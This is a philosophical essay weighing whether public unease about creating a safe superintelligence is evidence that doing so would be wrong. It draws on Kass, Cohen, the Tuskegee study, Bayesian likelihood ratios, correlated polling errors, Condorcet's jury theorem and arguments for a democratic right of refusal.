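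Sometimes later generations decide that the revulsion was right and that those who lacked it were badly wrong. In 1932, the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in several hundred poor black men near Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and continued to withhold treatment after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. The researchers published their results openly in medical journals. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, was appalled by the study and complained in 1966. In 1969, a panel of experts reviewed the study and let it continue. When the Associated Press published the story in 1972, the public was horrified and the study ended within months.

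The people with the most experience of the Tuskegee study were among the least disturbed by it, while newcomers saw at once what was wrong. The familiarity objection would lead us to expect the opposite. But the case gives Kass only limited support, because anyone who knew the facts could also explain what was wrong. The doctors had lied to sick men and let them go without a cure. The case shows that people can become used to a grave wrong, but not whether repugnance detects wrongs that no one can explain.

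### Learning and dulling

Kass explains why repugnance fades by quoting Raskolnikov, the student who becomes a murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*: "man gets used to everything—the beast!" Raskolnikov has just met a family that lives on what the eldest daughter earns as a prostitute, and he is disgusted that they have wept over it and grown used to it. But a moment later, he wonders whether he is wrong about mankind. If people aren't beasts, he thinks, then perhaps the horror was only prejudice and there are no barriers at all.

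Neither of Raskolnikov's explanations is right in every case. Americans who stopped being repelled by interracial marriage had lost a prejudice, while the doctors at Tuskegee had lost, or never had, a proper concern for their patients. Falling disapproval in a poll could reflect either kind of loss.

The same is true of individuals who change their minds. The Washington Examiner's *Liberalism and Cloning* (1998) describes how Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar, argued in the early 1970s that cloning would turn human beings into objects, but wrote in 1997 that a campaign against the unnatural might be more fearsome than the innovation it opposed. The article presents this as part of liberalism's moral decline. Tribe had not met any clones by 1997, so familiarity with them can't explain the change. He gave reasons, such as the danger that a ban would stigmatise unconventional families,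 and assessing those reasons is a better way to judge his change of mind than asking whether he still finds cloning repugnant.

People also remember this history selectively. Defenders of new technology tend to mention IVF rather than lobotomy, which won its inventor a Nobel Prize in 1949 and now horrifies almost everyone, and opponents do the reverse. We remember the public's early revulsion at IVF as a mistake partly because IVF worked. If the first ten babies had been severely disabled, people might now say that revulsion was wise.

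Both lists leave out technologies that nobody adopted. Kass mentions an artificial heart powered by plutonium, which American federal agencies refused to develop. Since it was never built, we can't tell whether people would have come to regard it as calmly as they regard pacemakers or whether a leak would have confirmed their worst fears. When a technology is stopped because people find it repugnant, nobody finds out whether their repugnance was mistaken.

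Even so, the simplest way to distinguish learning from dulling is to look at what happened before people's attitudes changed. If they relaxed after evidence answered their objection, as when Louise Brown was born healthy, they probably learned something. If they relaxed after years of jokes and advertisements, with no new information, they were probably dulled. It also helps to ask people who changed their minds what they used to believe and why they now think it false. People who have learned can usually answer, while those who have been dulled tend to say that it no longer bothers them.

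If repugnance fades because people's moral sense has dulled, they should also become less sensitive in other situations. Soldiers who get used to killing may become rougher with prisoners, but a medical student who gets used to dissection normally remains gentle with her patients. It also matters what the people most affected think once they are free to speak. People conceived by IVF seldom complain that their parents used it, while survivors of the Tuskegee syphilis study sued the government.

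For AI, a researcher could follow two groups for a year. One would use increasingly capable AI systems every day but receive no new information about them, and the other would study how such systems work, what has gone wrong with them and what people have gained from them. If repugnance towards a safe superintelligence fell only in the first group, familiarity would seem to have dulled it.

### Cohen's defence of what already exists

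G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, thought some attachment to the status quo was perfectly reasonable. In "Rescuing Conservatism", published in 2011 after his death, he argued that people have reason to keep existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. Someone who cared only about the total value in the world would scrap a good painting whenever that made room for a slightly better one. Cohen thought such a person would not really value paintings, only the value they contain.

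Most of us agree with Cohen about people we love. A mother offered a cleverer and kinder boy in exchange for her son would be horrified, and we wouldn't accuse her of status quo bias. She would fail a crude version of the reversal test, since she doesn't want a worse son either, but she can explain that she wants to keep the son she has. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for the status quo, so if Cohen is right, her preference is not an example of it.

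Cohen remained a radical egalitarian and saw no reason to conserve injustice, because it isn't valuable. He also accepted that a large enough improvement could justify losing something good. His argument therefore couldn't support keeping malaria, and it might not support refusing a cure to preserve a valuable tradition.

Attachment to the status quo does not directly support keeping humans as the most capable minds on Earth, because being the most capable is a rank, and a rank can be lost without damage to whatever held it. Ulm Minster, in Germany, was the tallest church in the world until the Sagrada Família in Barcelona overtook it in 2025. The people of Ulm may have been sorry, but they still have the same church. If a superintelligence appeared tomorrow and did nothing, humans would likewise lose their rank and keep everything else.

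Our rank in intelligence does not seem to be part of who we are, though someone might argue that it is. If a woman learned that kind and far more intelligent beings had lived on a distant planet for a million years, she would have to accept that humans had never been the most intelligent beings in the universe. But it would be odd for her to conclude that her life had been worth less than she thought.

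Cohen's argument is stronger when applied to things that might depend on our being the most capable. People govern themselves, argue about what is just, and work for years on unsolved problems. These practices exist and are valuable, and a superintelligence could end them even if it harmed no one. A mathematician who had spent her life on a conjecture might be offered a machine that would prove it within hours, along with every other conjecture she could think of. She could still do mathematics for pleasure, as people still play chess, but she would no longer be finding out what nobody knew. Cohen gives her a reason to regret this even if the machine's proofs are better than hers.

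This is a defence of some of the unease about superintelligence, and it fits the reconstruction's claim that people are right to value deciding for themselves how to live. But it applies only to people who can name something valuable that they want to keep, and it gives them a reason to protect that thing. That reason does not prove that building a superintelligence would be wrong. If the system could leave mathematics and government to humans, Cohen's reason would favour making it do so.

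### Whether people could get used to it in time

Superintelligence resembles IVF more than cloning in that many people badly want what its supporters promise. Patients with incurable diseases would have as obvious a reason to welcome it as infertile couples had to welcome the birth of Louise Brown. If a superintelligence were built and went well, public opinion might therefore shift in its favor, as it did with IVF, and quite quickly.

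But IVF allowed a small trial. Doctors could help one couple have one child, and everyone else could see the result. People who still disapproved could avoid the treatment, and clinics could have closed if the early children had been unwell. Cloning a single baby would have been almost as limited an experiment. Kass told Congress that the decision on cloning would make "a permanently different world", which was probably an exaggeration. The claim is more reasonable for a mind that might soon affect nearly everyone, including people who wanted nothing to do with it.

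Bostrom and Ord would warn us not to count only the risks of creating superhuman minds, because unfamiliar benefits are hard to imagine. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our small-brained ancestors, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. If the tribe had refused, it would have missed literature, music and medicine, none of which it could have foreseen. But the tribe was deciding whether to become more intelligent itself, and it might reasonably have felt differently about creating modern humans as a separate species and living alongside them.

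A delay would give people time to examine their objections and to learn from less capable systems. But each new system would also make the next one seem less strange, even if people had learned nothing that helps them judge whether building it is right.

People would experience a superintelligence itself only after it was created, when they might rely on it for food and medicine or be unable to switch it off. If it had moral status, it would also be an existing valuable thing, and Cohen's argument would give people a moral reason to keep it.

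## Weighing the unease and deciding what it justifies

If nobody could undo the creation of a superintelligence, people would have to decide whether to create one using evidence available beforehand. Public unease is part of that evidence, and a likelihood ratio roughly measures its weight, as it did for the sour milk.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A woman has read the arguments and thinks there is a 30% chance that creating a superintelligence would be wrong even if it were safe. She then learns that unease about it is widespread. She thinks unease on this scale would be 80% likely if creating a superintelligence were wrong, and still 60% likely if it were not, because people often recoil from harmless things.

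She can picture 100 projects that look like this one. Thirty are wrong, and the public is uneasy about 24 of them. Seventy are permissible, and the public is uneasy about 42 of those. So the public is uneasy about 66 projects, of which 24, or about 36%, are wrong. The table shows what happens if she changes her second estimate.

| Chance of unease if it is wrong | Chance of unease if it is not wrong | Wrong projects among those that cause unease | Her new estimate that it is wrong |
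|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 24 of 80 | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 24 of 66 | 36% |
| 80% | 20% | 24 of 38 | 63% |

Kass and Caplan could agree that most people would recoil from something truly wrong. They disagree about how likely people are to recoil from something permissible. Prejudice, fear, films and attachment to the status quo matter because they could make people uneasy about a permissible project, which would bring the two likelihoods closer together.

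The table uses Bayes' theorem. In 1998, Loren Meierding used the theorem to defend the ancient argument that widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists. His argument depends on a similar estimate of how common the belief would be if it were false.

The result also depends on the starting figure. Someone who began at 5% would reach only about 17% on the most favourable row. And if the woman's 30% already reflects her own unease, or arguments that spell out what troubles the public, she will count some of the same evidence twice.

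### How often people recoil from permissible inventions

A historian could estimate the second likelihood by listing past technologies, including those that nobody adopted, and recording how the public felt about each one when it was new. If the list included twenty permissible technologies and people had been uneasy about twelve of them, the estimate would be 60%. The usual examples, such as IVF and lobotomy, can't replace this count because each side chose the ones that suited it.

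The result would depend on which inventions the historian included. Hardly anyone felt moral horror at the dishwasher, so a list full of household appliances would make unease about permissible inventions look very rare. Such unease would probably look common if she included only inventions that changed how people are born, die or think. This narrower list is fairer, because superintelligence is strange enough to disturb people whether or not creating it is wrong. But the list would be short, and she would have to decide which of its entries were wrong. She would probably rely on present-day opinion, which people formed partly by getting used to the technologies that survived.

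About 30% of Americans said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, but about half would accept it on some terms. If she counts the first group's unease as evidence, she would also have to count the second group's acceptance. Almost everyone condemns incest between a father and daughter, so if creating a safe superintelligence were as obviously wrong, we would expect far more than 30% to rule it out. We would expect a divided public if the question were hard, and it could be hard whichever answer is right. That brings the two likelihoods closer together.

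### Two thousand people who count as twenty

A poll of 2,000 people seems to be much stronger evidence than one person's unease. In the 36% example, the unease multiplied the odds of wrongness by four-thirds. If ten people each gave independent evidence of that strength, the odds would rise almost eighteenfold, and the woman's 30% would become 88%. With a few dozen such people, she would be practically certain.

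However, people's errors are rarely independent. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two respondents. It is 0 if one person's mistake tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. Then n respondents are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 2,000 respondents and r = 0.05, the denominator is about 101, so the respondents count as about 20 independent ones. Polling more people would barely help, because at that correlation even a million respondents would count as no more than 20. The decision theorists Clemen and Winkler published this analysis in 1985 in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

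Nobody knows how strongly people's errors about superintelligence are correlated, but people who share information can agree very closely. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at Time magazine who forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other researchers found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 for medical judgements. Some of this agreement comes from experts being right about the same things, so their errors should be less correlated than their forecasts. But if the errors of the thirteen did correlate at 0.60, together they would count as fewer than two independent forecasters.

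Modest copying is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. Theorists often imagine an "opinion leader" whom everyone else sometimes follows, and Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows how to translate this influence into a correlation. Suppose people adopt one famous commentator's view 22% of the time and otherwise make up their own minds. If he is exactly as reliable as they are, the correlation between any two of them is about 0.05.

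### Condorcet's theorem and its reverse

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting a crowd in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, greater than one half, and their errors are independent. Condorcet proved that as the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. Similarly, the more times you toss a coin slightly weighted towards heads, the more likely it is that most of the tosses land heads.

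If each of 19 independent judges is right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 67% of the time. With 2,000 such judges, the majority is wrong only a few times in a million. Correlated errors can undo roughly that much improvement, since 2,000 people whose errors correlate at 0.05 are equivalent to about 20 independent judges. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of AI models that vote on answers, approximates a majority's accuracy from this effective number of voters. For the 2,000 correlated judges, its formula also gives about 67%.

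The formula for the effective number measures how widely the vote varies, and it can still overstate a majority's accuracy when a single source influences everyone. When the famous commentator is right, about 65% of his public is right too, but when he is wrong, only about 43% is. A majority of 2,000 people will therefore almost always agree with him and, like him, be right 55% of the time. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for shared influences. Larger groups still do better in this version, but the evidence and influences their members share limit the accuracy of even an enormous group. For superintelligence, those influences include a handful of films and a few weeks of news.

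Condorcet's result also depends on each voter being right more than half the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 19 is right about 33% of the time, and the majority in a group of 2,000 is almost never right. Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, notes that prejudice could push voters below one half. A bigger poll on mixed marriage in 1958 would have made anyone who trusted majorities more confident in the wrong answer.

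Schamberger also doubts that voters do better than chance on moral questions in general. If moral facts are the same everywhere and voters are good at finding them, he argues, democracies should reach strikingly similar decisions, but their laws on euthanasia and drugs differ sharply. To answer the objection that different circumstances might explain this, he imagines British and American legislators moving permanently to each other's countries and exchanging seats. He expects they would transform the policies they inherited, even though each country's circumstances would be unchanged.

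He disputes the general claim that democracies tend to be right, but accepts that most politicians may be right about particular subjects. Creating a superior mind may be one of those subjects. But a defender of the argument from repugnance can't take this for granted, because Condorcet's theorem assumes that individuals are reliable and doesn't show that they are.

### What agreement adds

John Stuart Mill thought other people's opinions were only second-hand evidence, and that a thinker should look for the reasons behind them. Once she has those reasons, in his view, she can ignore how many people hold the opinion. The philosopher Thomas Kelly disagrees in *Consensus Gentium* (2011), because even someone who has all the evidence can misjudge it, and other people's conclusions are a check on her own. If four friends add up a restaurant bill and each get a different total from yours, you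 should doubt your arithmetic even though you have seen every item.

On Thomas Kelly's view, if many thoughtful people object to a safe superintelligence, someone who finds every argument against it weak has some reason to suspect that she has weighed those arguments badly. An opponent likewise has some reason to suspect her own weighing if many thoughtful people would accept it.

Thomas Kelly also accepts that agreement can be worthless as evidence. He imagines framing a butler so skilfully that everyone reasonably believes the butler is guilty. Kelly himself would have no reason to believe it, because he knows what produced the belief. Similarly, a screenwriter who had invented the only murderous machine that people ever pictured could learn little from their horror of such machines. Hill and Garner (2021), in *Virtue signalling and the Condorcet Jury theorem*, raise a related problem about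 people who express moral judgements to look good, since their wish to conform makes their agreement weaker evidence.

Philosophers also disagree about what moral agreement is evidence for. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, argues that if moral facts existed independently of our minds, we should expect a lot of moral disagreement, but that we find surprisingly little. He concludes that there are no such facts. Schamberger expects agreement if there are moral facts, but only when voters are good at discovering them. Since they disagree about whether moral facts would lead to agreement or disagreement, we should put little trust in a precise estimate of how likely public unease would be if creating a superintelligence were wrong.

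### Putting enthusiasm through the same tests

Kass believed that technology's glamour too easily leaves people "enchanted and enslaved" (quoted in McConnell and Kennett). An engineer's excitement at the idea of a superior mind is also a gut reaction, and it may have as little to do with right and wrong as repugnance does.

An engineer's shares in an AI company are an obvious reason to be suspicious of her judgement. Rawls wanted judgements from people who stood to gain or lose nothing, and she fails that condition as clearly as a truck driver who might lose his job. Someone could ask her whether she would be just as keen on superintelligence if a rival built it and her shares became worthless.

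Habit may also play a part. A researcher who has spent ten years making each system better than the last may want to build a superintelligence simply because it comes next. We could test this by asking her what it could do for people that a less capable system could not. If she has no answer but still finds stopping unthinkable, she may be attached to constant progress the way other people are attached to the status quo.

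Temperament is harder to detect. Some people love novelty and risk and might find any enormous project exciting. If enthusiasm for superintelligence is more common among people who like skydiving and untested gadgets, it is probably better evidence of their temperament than of whether building superintelligence is right.

Enthusiasts' errors may be correlated too. Many of the engineers work for the same few companies, studied the same subjects and hear the same arguments from their colleagues. If their errors correlated at 0.6, a thousand of them would count as fewer than two independent judges.

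These tests affect only the feeling that creating a superior mind would be splendid in itself, which is the real counterpart of repugnance. They don't affect the practical case for superintelligence. The hope that it would cure diseases depends on evidence about biology and computing, so showing that an optimist is rich or reckless doesn't refute it. If repugnance and the feeling of splendor both turned out to be worthless as evidence, the woman in the worked example would be left with the 30% she got from the arguments.

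### What a given weight permits

Whether to ban superintelligence depends on both the chance that creating it is wrong and how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose, as a simplification, that people can compare how bad it would be to create a superintelligence wrongly with the benefits they would lose by banning a permissible one. If the chance of wrongness is 30%, a ban is worthwhile only if the wrong would be at least 2.3 times as bad as the loss. At 36% the figure is 1.75, and at 63% it is about 0.6. Evidence from repugnance can therefore considerably lower the ratio needed to justify a ban, but someone still has to judge the actual ratio. Anyone who thinks some wrongs should never be traded against benefits would reject this comparison.

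Even a likelihood ratio slightly above one could justify further inquiry, because a researcher could run the survey experiments described earlier within months, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building a superintelligence. If most opponents dropped their objection once they believed the system was safe, governments could concentrate on safety.

The builders would have to do more if they bore a burden of proof. A regulator might require them to explain why curing a disease needs a mind superior to ours in almost every way, when a system that excelled only at biology might be enough. A 36% chance of serious wrongdoing seems to justify that demand, because builders with a good answer would lose little by giving it. This requirement is milder than Kass's claim that the burden falls entirely on those who dismiss repugnance, because the regulator could accept the builders' answer.

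Delaying superintelligence can lead to deaths it would have prevented. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers the interests of people who already exist, most of whom will die of age or illness if nothing changes. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, though the best plan in many cases is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if a superintelligence would cure it, a year's delay might result in roughly that many deaths. According to a note to the paper's forum version, an overall judgement would also depend on other important factors.

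Creating a superintelligence might be wrong even if it were safe, and that possibility changes the case for delay. Engineers can use a pause to make a dangerous system safer. But if creating a safe one is wrong now, it will probably still be wrong in five years, so waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. A delay based on repugnance therefore needs a programme of research and public debate, and a date by which someone has to judge the results.

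A permanent ban would give up the most benefits, so it needs the strongest evidence. Even at 63%, people would have more than a one-in-three chance of giving up those benefits for no good moral reason. Supporters of a ban can reply that it is easier to reverse than a superintelligence, because a later parliament can repeal a law but may be unable to switch the system off. This is a good reason to prefer a ban when the evidence is finely balanced.

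But refusing to build can have irreversible effects too, since nobody can bring back a patient who died waiting for a cure. A ban might also require governments to monitor powerful computers for decades, and officials rarely give up such powers willingly. So irreversibility doesn't automatically favour a ban. However, a long delay would mostly harm people alive now who can't wait, whereas an irreversible mistake could affect everyone who comes after them.

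### Whether the public may simply refuse

Bostrom's comparison with surgery suggests another argument against building a superintelligence. A surgeon may be right that an operation is worth the risk, but he must not perform it on a competent adult who refuses, even if the only reason she gives is that the idea repels her. He must respect her refusal because it is her body, even though the refusal doesn't show that the operation would be a mistake.

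Perhaps the public is entitled to refuse a project that would affect everyone, whether or not people's feelings track moral truth. This argument would hold even if the likelihood ratio were one, meaning that unease was not evidence either way. It also requires counting people differently. Someone weighing unease as evidence should discount answers that are ill-informed or copied from a commentator, but in a vote, everyone counts equally, including people who fear AI only because they have seen *The Terminator*.

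Several writers on democracy support something like this. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and that without one, elites would control AI and answer to nobody. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. A company director who imposes a superintelligence on everyone because he is sure it is good for them fails this test, even if he is right. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar complaint in *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which accuses companies of pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent".

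One objection is that majorities have no right to forbid something just because they dislike it. Most Americans in 1958 disapproved of marriage between black and white people, but that gave them no authority over the couples. A defender of a public veto can answer that a couple's marriage leaves everyone else free to live as before, while a superintelligence might not. This answer applies only to systems with such wide effects. The public's claim to a veto would be much weaker if a superintelligence only answered a few scientists' questions about enzymes.

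A general right to refuse new technology would also have been disastrous. Nobody asked the public to approve the printing press, and if a majority had been able to forbid it, many people who now benefit from it might never have done so. The right is more plausible for a project that people can neither avoid nor reverse, which might be true of a superintelligence but isn't true of most inventions.

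Refusing to build a superintelligence could also do a serious injustice to people who are ill. If a healthy majority rejected it because it made them uncomfortable, a dying minority would lose their best hope of a cure. Schamberger discusses the view that wide acceptance of a law is a moral reason to adopt it, but that other reasons can outweigh this one, and that popularity therefore cannot justify an unjust law. Wide opposition to superintelligence should probably also count as a reason that others can outweigh. The public might have the right to decide and still decide unjustly, and the patients could reasonably demand a better explanation than discomfort.

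It is also unclear who counts as the public. An American majority cannot refuse or consent on behalf of Indians or Brazilians. If every country had a veto, one government could deny the rest of the world a cure, but if no country had one, the first company to build a superhuman mind would decide for everyone.

A poll isn't a convincing way to give or refuse consent either, since many respondents have only just heard of the subject. The public statement supporting a prohibition, published by the Future of Life Institute, calls for "strong public buy-in" but doesn't specify how much support that would take. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) proposes a mathematical model of collective consent and holds that society should not be taken to consent to an option that only a few voters accept, though the exact threshold depends on the decision. For something as far-reaching as superintelligence,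 a bare majority in one poll would be too little, and a law passed after long public debate would have a better claim to represent public consent.

The philosopher David Estlund argues that even if some experts would decide better than the public, nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those shut out of the decision could fairly object to being ruled by them. His argument seems especially strong for AI, since many of the people who know most about it also make their living from it.

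Consenting to a superintelligence might be harder to justify than refusing one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that political authority depends on conditional authorisation among relative equals, and that this authorisation would become unconditional if a superintelligence shaped political decisions, because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement. Voters can dismiss a government, but if they approved a superintelligence that they could not later switch off, neither they nor their children could withdraw the permission. So even if a majority has the right to refuse such a system, it may not have the right to accept one for everyone.
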